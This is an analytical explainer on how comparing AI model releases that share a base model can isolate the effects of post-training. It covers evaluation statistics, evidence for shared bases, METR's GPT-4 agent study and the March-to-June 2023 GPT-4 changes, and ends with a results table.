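# What successive releases built on the same base model show about post-training

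## Base models, post-training and the logic of the comparison

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text and then produces text. Companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the larger stage, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. The result is called the base model. Post-training is everything after that, and it turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. Pretraining is so expensive that developers like to reuse the base model. They give it better post-training and release the result as a new version, sometimes under the old name with a new date. A fixed, dated version is called a snapshot. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-4-0613 is the June 13, 2023 snapshot of GPT-4.

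Two releases built on the same base model form a kind of natural experiment. If the later one scores higher on a test, the improvement should come from post-training, because both share the same pretraining. These comparisons matter mostly because companies publish so little about how they train their models, which leaves outsiders few other ways to learn how much post-training alone can change a model. The inference rests on several assumptions, some of which fail fairly often.

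### What goes into each stage

The developer splits the pretraining text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training starts with random weights (the network's adjustable numbers). The network is shown a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then changes the weights slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. The base model is the network that results after trillions of repetitions.

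John Schulman, who then led post-training at OpenAI, described base models and post-training in a 2024 interview with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. A base model can generate text that looks like a random web page, in many different voices, and its probabilities tend to be well calibrated. It is not specifically geared toward helping, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training aims at a much narrower range of behavior, that of a helpful assistant.

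The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning. The developer continues training the network to predict the next token, now on prompts paired with good answers written by people or other models. The network learns to answer like the examples. This can take surprisingly little data. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi, and Schulman recalled that about 30 examples of the model explaining that it couldn't do such things were enough to fix the problem. The fix also generalized to abilities that the examples never mentioned.

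Preference training starts from a prompt, two or more answers from the model, and a person's judgment of which answer is better. In the classic recipe, the developer first trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. Then, during reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model grades them, and training makes the highly graded ones more probable. The resulting model gives answers that people tend to like. Training for such answers can also make the model right more often, but it doesn't always.

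Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces human judgment with a test. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer, or writes code that has to pass a set of checks, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The trained model solves more problems of that kind, often by first writing out a long chain of reasoning. Josh McGrath, a post-training researcher at OpenAI, said in Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* that the mathematics belongs to the same family as that of preference training, and that what differs is the data and how far the signal can be trusted. Checking a sum gives a more reliable signal than asking a person which of two essays is better. Developers can also choose whether to reward only the final result or each step along the way.

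People in the field disagree about how much pretraining and later techniques each contribute to a model's abilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the later techniques mostly make use of an intelligence that pretraining produces, and gives this as the reason to track pretraining closely. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness (the program around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and retries) lets the model apply it. On either view, a large gain from post-training might be mainly elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the base model already had. A same-base comparison can show how large the gain was, but not, by itself, whether the base already had the ability.

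### Measuring the base, and measuring the release

The standard measure of a base model is its pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. It is the average negative log probability that the model gave to each token of some text it had not seen in training. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂) + … + ln p(x_T)]

where p(x_t) is the probability the model assigned to the t-th token, given all the tokens before it. Lower is better.

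Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.02. (The numbers are invented.) The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91. Their average, 2.30, is the loss on these three tokens. Raising e to the power of the loss gives a perplexity of 10, which means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely options. A better model that gave "chocolate" 0.04, with the other probabilities unchanged, would have a loss of 2.07.

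With base-2 logarithms, the same sum is in bits. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows why researchers so often describe pretraining as compression. The total is the smallest number of bits in which anyone who has the model could store the text without loss, so a model that predicts the text better can also compress it more.

Pretraining loss is useful here because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Two releases on one base therefore have the same pretraining loss, however far apart their exam results are. But this also means that loss can't show what post-training adds, which is its great limitation. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that it misses "at least half the picture",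 and he adds that different ways of cutting text into tokens give different scores. In the three-token example, if another model cut "chocolate" into two tokens and gave the whole word the same probability, the total would still be 6.91, but dividing by four instead of three would give 1.73. The second model would look better even though it predicted the text equally well. Comparisons across models therefore need a correction for tokenization and a common text. OpenAI's published series has a common text, since Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe it as 13 models measured on one fixed set of the company's own code.

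The simplest way to compare releases is by the share of questions each gets right on a single benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, currently uses 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, from the same table of results. Before doing so, it rescales the raw scores so that random guessing on a multiple-choice test counts as zero and the best possible score on a test with faulty questions counts as one. For example, an older version of the FrontierMath benchmark had errors in 43% of the problems in its main tiers, so a raw score of 57% there counts as full marks. Epoch AI treats versions of GPT-4o released on different days as separate models, as a same-base comparison requires.

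On this scale, Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) at 147.1, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 153.1. The interval around o3's score runs from 145.3 to 148.5, which is about as wide as the gap between o3 and GPT-5. The index can therefore detect a new generation of models but will often be too coarse to detect a modest revision.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant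 to AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. Time horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, so a model with twice that horizon would still fall inside the range.

### From a difference in scores to a cause

A score on any of these tests depends on at least four things: the base model B, the post-training P, the harness H and the amount of computation C that the model spends on each answer. Write the score as S(B, P, H, C). For an earlier and a later release on one base, the quantity of interest is

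S(B, P₂, H, C) − S(B, P₁, H, C)

Only P changes in the formula, so we attribute the difference to P. This inference requires that whatever the other letters stand for actually stayed the same.

Developers seldom say outright that two releases share a base model, so the evidence has to come from their documents, from knowledge cutoffs (the dates after which a model's training data contains little or nothing) or, where a company publishes its weights, from the weights themselves. Whether two releases share a base can also be ambiguous, because a developer may take an existing base and run more next-token training on new data, called continued pretraining or mid-training. The later release then descends from the same network as the earlier one but has been trained on more data. Attributing the whole difference to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would wrongly include the effects of that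 additional data.

The harness is the easiest condition to overlook. On software tasks, it determines which files the model can see, whether it can run its own code and how many tries it gets. Developers often report results from their own harness, and they may well improve it between releases. Even an identical harness can favor the later release if that release was trained with those exact tools and the earlier one was not.

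Computation per answer also complicates the comparison. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities began to improve faster around the time that reasoning models arrived. It noted that, within the same few months, developers spent more computation on answering and relied more heavily on reinforcement learning in post-training, and their models began to write out reasoning before replying. An index built from one coding benchmark, which allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. The size of a post-training gain can therefore depend a good deal on how tightly the test restricts the model.

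The obvious remedy is to match C, but it isn't clear what to hold equal, because longer reasoning is partly a product of post-training. If the later release does better because it has learned to think for longer, giving both releases the same number of tokens removes a real effect of the training, while letting both run freely counts extra token use as extra skill. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they answer different questions. A later release can also use fewer tokens and still improve, as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did relative to GPT-5 on test scores, according to Latent Space. The ECI does not resolve this, because it takes each model's best result across its thinking-effort settings.

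The comparison also assumes that the benchmark measures the same skill in both releases. The later release usually comes out when the benchmark is better known, and its developer has had more time to train on similar problems or, by accident, on the same ones. If that training raised the score, the difference is still technically due to post-training, but it is weak evidence of improvement in the skill the benchmark was meant to measure.

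Comparing releases built on the same base model shows the effect of post-training on that base only. Schulman remarked that a stronger model may do the right thing without special training, while a weaker one needs a lot of data for each skill. The same improvement in post-training could add ten points on one base and two on another, so it is risky to assume that a gain measured on an old model will be the same on a new one.

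### Two meanings of "contribution"

Suppose a base model scores 20% on a test, the first release built on it scores 60%, and a second release on the same base scores 65%. Post-training contributed 45 points if we compare the second release with the base model, or 5 points if we compare it with the first release. Both figures are correct, and people who argue about whether post-training "matters" are sometimes using different ones.

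The performance gap between the raw base model and a release reflects everything post-training does, including teaching the model to answer in the expected form. This gap is hard to measure fairly. A base model that responds to an exam question by writing more questions will fail, even if it could have supplied the answer. Testers therefore usually show it a few worked examples first, but the size of the gap then depends on how well they do this. Outsiders can rarely measure the gap for the leading models because the companies tend not to release the raw base.

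Public comparisons nearly always concern the gap between two releases, which measures only the improvement in post-training from one to the other. The first release had already been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the gap excludes the gains they had produced by then. A small gap is therefore compatible with post-training that improves the base model enormously, provided the first release's post-training improved it nearly as much. The gap can also be negative, when a revision that improves one thing damages another. It also does not show the most that post-training could achieve, since a third attempt on the same base might do much better.

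This second quantity can also be estimated as a rate across many models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among 19 reasoning models with public weights, the ECI score at a given pretraining loss rose by about 6.9 points a year. This rate includes improvement from everything that pretraining loss doesn't capture, and it does not measure how much post-training adds to a base model in total.

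### How much of a gap is chance

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone might have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and for two separate runs the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). As a rule of thumb, a difference of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be luck.

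If a score rises from 33% to 49% on a set of 500 tasks, the two scores have standard errors of 2.1 and 2.2 percentage points, which combine to 3.1. The 16-point rise is therefore about 5.2 standard errors, far more than the choice of questions could plausibly produce. If a score falls from 51% to 39% on 198 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points and the difference has one of 5.0, so the 12-point fall is about 2.4 standard errors. That fall is probably real, but it would be good to see it repeated.

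Both calculations treat the two runs as independent, which wastes information when the models answered the same questions. Some questions are hard for nearly every model and some are easy. An unlucky draw of hard ones pulls both scores down together and leaves the difference between them more or less alone. Subtracting question by question removes that shared part of the noise:

SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

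Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the 198-question case shrinks from 5.0 points to 3.5, and the same 12-point fall is 3.4 standard errors. Scores from two releases built on the same base are probably more correlated than scores from unrelated models, so pairing should reduce the standard error more for them. Pairing requires the results for each question, but developers usually publish only the totals.

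Two other things make the error larger. First, questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will tend to miss them all. In Miller's own data, allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. Second, models generate text partly at random, so the same model's score can change between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such statistics. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the error. In one of Miller's examples, four tries per question halve the variance.

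*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of the two examples above, the 16-point rise would still be two to three standard errors, but the 12-point fall would be only 1 to 1.5, too small to distinguish safely from noise without the question-by-question results.

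## How one can tell that two releases share a base

A developer knows which base model each of its releases was built on, but outsiders usually have to infer it. The best evidence is the weights, which can make the answer nearly certain. Price is the weakest evidence and proves very little. It is generally easier to show that two releases have different bases than that they share one, because one clear mismatch can rule out a shared base, while many unrelated models have the same cutoff date or price.

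### Published weights

If a developer publishes the weights of both releases, anyone can compare them number by number. Pretraining starts from random weights, so two networks pretrained separately end up with unrelated numbers in the same positions, even if they have the same design and learned from the same text. Post-training usually moves the weights only a little. A common measure of resemblance between two lists of weights, a and b, is their cosine similarity:

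cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

The similarity between two lists of weights is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. If the weights average zero, chance typically shifts the similarity of two unrelated lists of n weights by about 1/√n. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million weights, so the shift is about 0.0002. A similarity of 0.9 is therefore almost certainly not due to chance.

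A false negative is more of a worry than a false positive. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its neurons, which moves the weights around without changing the model's behavior, so a tester has to match up the neurons before comparing the weights. High similarity also doesn't show what the developer did between the two releases, because fine-tuning and continued pretraining both start from the old weights. To find that out, one needs the model card, the document that comes with a published model and often names its base.

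### Official statements

The leading companies seldom publish weights, so the next best evidence is what they state about a model's origin. The EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of each model's training content, on a form with a field for "model dependencies". OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model" in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), and makes the same statement in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Companies have some reason to fill in the form carefully, because fines for non-compliance can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

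But under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the field covers only modifications of a model "already placed on the Union market". A developer that builds two products on a base it never released can leave that base unmentioned, because neither product is strictly a modification of the other. Taken literally, OpenAI's phrase "a prior model" would include an unreleased base, but the company was answering a narrower question. Its statement is good evidence that GPT-5.2 is not simply GPT-5.1 with more training, and somewhat weaker evidence that the two have different bases. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) has only "Not applicable" in the same field, which is even less informative.

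OpenAI also applies its data disclosures for GPT-5.2 to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", without naming them. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 are the obvious candidates. AIAL, a research lab in Dublin, tracks these summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists neither GPT-5.3 nor the main GPT-5.4 model among the published or missing ones. This may be because the GPT-5.2 summary covers them, but it could also be an oversight. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL complains that many developers don't make clear which derivatives a summary covers.

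### Knowledge cutoffs, stated and measured

Most developers state a knowledge cutoff for each model. If the later of two releases has a much later cutoff, it was trained on newer text, so the two probably differ by more than ordinary fine-tuning. The developer may have pretrained a new base or continued pretraining the old one, since either can move the cutoff.

A shared knowledge cutoff is weak evidence that two releases share a base. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026) lists January 2025 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the whole Gemini 3 line. Google may have reused a base, or it may have pretrained more than once on text that ended in the same month. A single date also describes a corpus only crudely. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.2 data as several datasets from different periods, some of it collected as late as August 2025.

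Outsiders can learn more by measuring how accurately a model answers questions about events from each month. The tester collects questions whose answers nobody could have known before a certain day. Deaths of well-known people work well because each has an exact date. The tester puts the same questions to every model, with web search switched off, and records correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. The tester then plots the share of correct answers against the month of the event and compares the whole curves, not only the points where they end.

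Mazur (2023), in *Exploring ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff*, ran an early knowledge-cutoff test on GPT-4 Turbo, asking about the deaths of 168 celebrities. The model gave 210 right answers out of 450 for March 2023. None of its answers showed knowledge of a death from April 1 onward, which agreed with OpenAI's stated cutoff of April 2023. Repeating the questions at five temperatures (settings for how random the output is) made little difference.

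Accuracy usually falls over some months before it reaches zero, because people go on writing about an event for years and a corpus collected in April contains little about March. A fall followed by a recovery is more informative, because it suggests continued pretraining. If a model is less accurate about late 2023 than about early 2024, the developer probably trained it first on a corpus that ended around late 2023, too early to contain much about those months, and later added a second corpus that concentrated on newer material.

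*LLMLagBench* (2025) makes a systematic benchmark out of this idea. The public version, PELCRA's *LLMLagBench*, has more than 1,700 questions about news from January 2021 to October 2025. The researchers grade each answer from 0 to 2 and then use an algorithm called PELT to find the months where accuracy shifts. It divides the timeline into stretches so as to minimize

(misfit within the stretches) + β × (number of breaks)

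where the penalty β keeps the algorithm from treating every wobble as a break. PELCRA found that models often have several partial cutoffs instead of a single one.

The penalty matters because monthly figures are noisy. The benchmark has about 29 questions per month, so if we count answers as right or wrong, a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of 9 percentage points in one month. Over six months, with about 175 questions, the standard error falls to 4 points. A one-month dip is therefore weak evidence of a real change, but chance is unlikely to explain a deep dip that lasts six months.

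### The curves for OpenAI's models

Outside analysts have plotted such curves for OpenAI's models, using dates of death. The accuracy of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 dips for deaths in late 2023 and recovers for those in the first half of 2024. The most natural reading is that all three start from GPT-4o's base, which OpenAI continued pretraining on text from early 2024. They may even share the same round of continued pretraining. GPT-5.2 has no dip in late 2023. It is less accurate about 2022 and 2023 than its predecessors, and much less accurate about the period from mid-2024 to mid-2025. This suggests a different base and a problem with how the model learned or recalls the newest material.

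Post-training can distort the curve, however. If the tester counts refusals as errors, a model that has learned to admit ignorance will seem to have forgotten facts. Refusals don't account for the drop from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, because a separate plot did not show a large enough fall in how often the models guessed. A model may also act as though the year were still 2024 and say that someone who died in 2025 is alive, even though its training data included the death.

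Even a perfect match could not prove that two releases share a base. The curve reflects what text a model learned from, and when, so two networks pretrained separately on the same corpus could have nearly the same curve. Some people doubt that GPT-5 has GPT-4o's base, because GPT-4o handles sound natively and GPT-5 does not. The curves alone can't rule out that GPT-5 is a new network trained on the old data. The curves also sometimes conflict with the official cutoff dates. OpenAI gives December 1, 2025 as the cutoff for GPT-5.5, but the model's measured knowledge fades around the end of 2024.

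### Tokenizers, verbal habits, price and speed

The first layer of a network has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, so a base model is tied to one tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A developer can replace the tokenizer, but then has to retrain the network to use the new one. Outsiders can often check whether two models use the same tokenizer by sending both the same text and comparing the number of tokens billed. GPT-4o came with a new vocabulary of roughly 200,000 tokens, twice the size of GPT-4's, which makes it very unlikely that the two share a base. A matching tokenizer is much weaker evidence that two models do share a base, because companies use the same tokenizer for many bases.

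People have also looked for signs of a shared base in models' output. They count the words that a model overuses, or try "glitch" tokens, which are in the vocabulary but were so rare in training that models react to them strangely. Overused words are poor evidence of a shared base when one model has learned from another's writing, because it can pick up the other's habits without inheriting its weights. OpenAI, for example, used text generated by GPT-5, its o-series and the GPT-4 family to train GPT-5.2. Loss figures, where a developer publishes them, can show that two bases differ, but equal losses don't show that they are the same.

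Prices can suggest the size of a network, since a larger one costs more to run. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI set the price of GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Terra costs $2.50 and $15, the same as GPT-5.4. This is consistent with each pair sharing a base, but a company might equally well keep its prices when it changes the base. GPT-5.6 Luna costs $1 and $6. AIAL raised the possibility that Luna is the base model for Sol, to explain why only Luna had a published summary. That is rather unlikely given that Sol's price per token is five times Luna's, because more post-training on the same network would not by itself make each token five times as expensive to produce.

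A higher price doesn't show that a release has a new base either. GPT-5.4 costs more per token than GPT-5.2, but it also accepts prompts more than twice as long, which may explain the increase. Higher speed is also inconclusive. The GPT-4o snapshot of November 2024 ran faster than the one before it, but a smaller network, better hardware, lighter traffic or weights stored at lower precision could each explain that.

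### Whether GPT-4 Turbo had a new base

In a 2024 study of how much post-training had improved GPT-4's performance as an agent, METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base.

The public evidence supports METR's caution but doesn't settle the question. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the cutoff for the original GPT-4 and April 2023 for GPT-4 Turbo, and Mazur's test confirmed the later date. GPT-4 Turbo was therefore trained on about a year and a half of newer text. OpenAI also charged a third as much for input and half as much for output for GPT-4 Turbo, which suggests a smaller or more efficient network. But the two models use the same tokenizer. OpenAI could have pretrained a new, cheaper base, or continued pretraining the old one and found a cheaper way to run it.

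Plotting both models' accuracy by date, back to about 2020, might help show whether GPT-4 Turbo was built on the old base. A dip in its accuracy around September 2021 would suggest the old base with newer text added, while a smooth curve would suggest a new base trained from scratch. METR was right to exclude it in either case, because even on the old base, so much additional pretraining would have made it impossible to tell how much of an improvement came from post-training.

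### Whether OpenAI stopped pretraining after GPT-4o

The case that a much longer series of releases shares a base depends on a claim from the research firm SemiAnalysis. On November 28, Dylan Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new frontier model that was "broadly deployed" since GPT-4o, from May 2024. If they are right, every main OpenAI model from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 was built on one base, and eighteen months of progress came from post-training and continued pretraining.

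People often repeat the claim without the words "broadly deployed", which makes it too strong. OpenAI released a larger model, GPT-4.5, in early 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes the model as a research preview and as an advance in unsupervised learning, which here means pretraining. GPT-4.5 is thus a counterexample to the shortened claim but not to what Patel and colleagues wrote.

The accuracy curves are consistent with the claim up to GPT-5.1, and a gap in the European filings may also support it. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025. GPT-5 came out a few days after that date, yet it appears on none of AIAL's lists. Even the list of missing summaries omits it, though that list includes OpenAI's open-weight model from the same week. GPT-5 may be absent because it counts as a version of an older model,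 but this is a guess about a preliminary list and therefore weak evidence.

The claim was soon out of date, if it was ever right. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, 2025, thirteen days after the article, and both the filing and the curve suggest that it had a new base. That makes it harder to believe, as some observers had, that GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first model on a new base. SemiAnalysis has since changed its assessment. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) reprints a July 2026 note in which the firm told clients that OpenAI "has overcome their pre-training issues". The wording implies that there had been problems, but it doesn't independently confirm them, because it comes from the same firm. OpenAI's filings for GPT-5.2 and later models don't settle which base GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were built on. It seems more likely than not that the models from GPT-4o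 to GPT-5.1 shared a base, which was updated along the way.

### What can change under an unchanged name

Two releases can share a name without sharing a base model. Three kinds of hidden change are particularly easy to mistake for the effect of post-training.

Continued pretraining is the hardest case to classify because the later release does descend from the earlier one. Imagine a test of 200 programming questions, 40 of which concern software that came out after the original training cutoff. The first release answers 90 of the 160 older questions and 10 of the 40 newer ones correctly, or 50% in total. After an update, the model gets 94 and 30 right, or 62%. An observer who knew only the totals would credit post-training with 12 points. The gain on the older questions is only 2.5 points, and most of the rest probably comes from newer text. Splitting a test by date can detect new facts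 but not a general improvement from additional pretraining on mathematics or code.

Someone who wants to know how much developers can improve a network of a given size and design can reasonably treat a base updated in this way as the same one, but the update spoils a comparison meant to isolate the effects of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

In distillation, a developer trains one network, often a smaller one, to imitate another's answers or the probabilities it assigns to each next token. The small network is cheaper to run, and the developer may sell it under the old name. It tends to keep the larger network's style and common skills but lose rare facts. An observer who assumed a shared base would wrongly conclude that new post-training had damaged the model's knowledge. If the small network instead learned from a newer and stronger model, it may beat the old release, and the observer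 would credit post-training with a gain that came from the stronger model's pretraining.

Lower numerical precision means storing each weight with fewer digits. Rounding 16-bit weights to 8 bits halves the memory the network needs and usually makes it faster. It also slightly changes the probability of each token. Most short answers stay the same, but a long chain of reasoning has more points where a small change could change the answer. If better post-training adds 3 points to a score and rounding removes 2, outsiders see an improvement of 1 point and underestimate the effect of the training.

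Dated snapshots reduce these risks but don't remove them, since outsiders have only the developer's word that a snapshot stays fixed. Undated names are worse because, for example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* is a second system card for models still called GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI warns in the original card, *GPT-5.6*, that its comparison scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. Anyone who copies an old model's score from one card and a new model's from another may therefore compare the wrong versions.

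## GPT-4 in 2023, from the raw base to the June update

GPT-4 is a rare case in which outsiders could test the raw base model as well as the releases built on it. OpenAI released gpt-4-0314 in March 2023 and gpt-4-0613 in June. In March 2024, METR published a comparison of the base model and both releases working as agents, carrying out tasks step by step with software tools.

METR wanted the study to give a rough idea of how much safety margin to leave when companies test models for dangerous abilities. A model that passes may become more capable later if the developer, or someone who steals the weights, improves the post-training.

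### From 5% to 30%

METR ran all three models in the same harness, which it called "basic". The harness gave the model a short prompt that explained its situation and the format for actions. The model wrote an action as text, the harness carried it out, and the model saw the result before writing the next action. It could only run Bash commands and Python code. For the base model, METR added a short demonstration of agent behavior to the prompt.

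Each model attempted 195 tasks from 12 families. Questions and reasoning problems made up 61% of the total weight. They included 50 hard science questions from the GPQA benchmark, 49 tasks from the GAIA benchmark for AI assistants, and 38 estimation problems. Most of the rest involved programming or computer systems, such as repairing a broken server, building a small web service, or keeping a program running while another tried to shut it down. METR ran each task three times in families with fewer than ten tasks, which tripled those families' weight.

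METR limited agents to 500,000 tokens per task and counted the whole prompt again at every step, so an agent with a 10,000-token history would reach the limit in about 50 steps. METR still intended the limit to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed. The agents' scores had leveled off by the time they reached it, so a higher limit would probably not have helped the base model much.

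The base model succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks and the June release on 30±6%. These are 95% intervals, so the standard errors are about 1 and 3 points, and the difference of 25 points is almost eight times its standard error. (METR gives the gain as 26 points, presumably because it subtracted before rounding.) METR calculated the intervals by resampling individual tasks, but results on tasks from the same family tend to be correlated, so the true standard errors are probably larger. Even if they were three times as large, the gain would be about 2.6 standard errors.

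METR's most elaborate agent gained about as much when METR replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. That comparison may understate the importance of post-training, because METR did most of its tuning on the GPT-4 agents and then applied the same methods to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which might have done better with as much tuning of its own. The two models also differed in their post-training, so the replacement doesn't measure the effect of a larger base alone.

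METR then tried to improve the June release's score by changing the agent built around it. It switched to OpenAI's chat format and added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and vision. It also trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings of actions, and had the agent propose eight actions at every step and take the one with the highest predicted rating. These changes raised the score from 30±6% to 38±6%, which METR reports as not statistically significant. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 8-point difference is a little under two standard errors of the difference. But both agents attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might be more sensitive, and the improvement could well be real.

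METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because METR could only do supervised fine-tuning, through OpenAI's public service, and never used human demonstrations to train the model that wrote the actions. The 8 points METR added are therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI could have added. It was easy to make the model do worse, since two open-source harnesses, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, scored noticeably lower than METR's simple one with the same model.

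### The choice of tasks and the base model's prompt

The size of the gain depends heavily on which tasks METR chose. It picked tasks that it thought would suit the agents of the time. For some task families, it first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo (which probably had a different base model) and kept the family only if that agent had some success. This tended to remove tasks on which every model would have scored zero.

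If METR had doubled the number of tasks by adding ones that none of the models could do, the base would have scored 2.5% and the June release 15%. The gain would have been 12.5 points instead of 25, although the June release would still have succeeded six times as often. METR acknowledges in its *Autonomy Evals Guide* that the tasks may fit the best GPT-4 agents too closely and so exaggerate the effect of post-training.

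The prompt is a bigger problem than the tasks, because METR spent only a day or two on it and thought better results were likely possible. GPQA had 20% of the weight, and its questions normally come with four possible answers. If METR kept that format, an agent that submitted a random letter for every GPQA question and failed everything else would score about 5%. The base model did no better than that, so it probably mostly failed to operate as an agent, whatever knowledge it had.

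Small lapses matter a great deal in this kind of test. Imagine a task that takes 20 actions, where one badly formatted action ruins the attempt. A model that gets the format right 90% of the time will complete all 20 steps in 12% of its attempts. At 99%, it will do so in 82%. Post-training that only made the format more reliable could therefore multiply the score without adding any skill at programming. (Real agents can often recover from an error, so the effect is usually smaller.)

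### New ability or elicitation

Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that post-training is best understood as elicitation. METR's result fits that view but doesn't establish it, because METR measured the base model with only one lightly tuned prompt.

The easiest test would be to prompt the base model better. If a month of work on the prompt raised its score from 5% to 25%, that would show that most of the gain from post-training was elicitation. If the score didn't rise, the result would be less conclusive, because a good prompt might exist that nobody had tried.

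Light fine-tuning would be more informative. A tester could train the base on a few hundred transcripts of agents doing unrelated tasks, enough to teach the format but not how to repair a server. If the base then scored close to 30%, it must already have had most of the necessary skills. If it stayed near 5% even with perfectly formatted actions, the June release had probably learned more than the format.

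The tester could also give the base model many attempts at each task. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, so repetition can reveal abilities that a single attempt would probably miss. This works only for tasks that are unlikely to be solved by luck, such as building a web service. On a question with four options, ten random guesses will include the right answer 94% of the time.

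Elicitation probably accounts for most of the 25 points, given how close the base model was to the guessing level and how little work went into its prompt. But some changes in habit are hard to classify as elicitation or new ability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, examined 31 failed runs by the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo. In 12, the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work. o1, a later reasoning model, did this in only 2 of 32 failed runs. A base model may be able to write every command a task requires and still repeat the one that failed, because patterns in ordinary text tend to continue. Training that breaks the habit makes the agent more capable, but whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

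### What changed between March and June

METR tested gpt-4-0314 in the same harness but showed its score only as a point on a chart, so the 25 points can't be divided exactly between the original post-training and the June update.

Other evidence on the update comes from a study that became famous for suggesting that GPT-4 had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June snapshots the same prompts and found large changes in both directions. These are GPT-4's results, including those that the researchers added when they revised the paper in October 2023:

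| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Code accepted exactly as written (50 problems) | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Multi-step questions, through a LangChain agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion-poll questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
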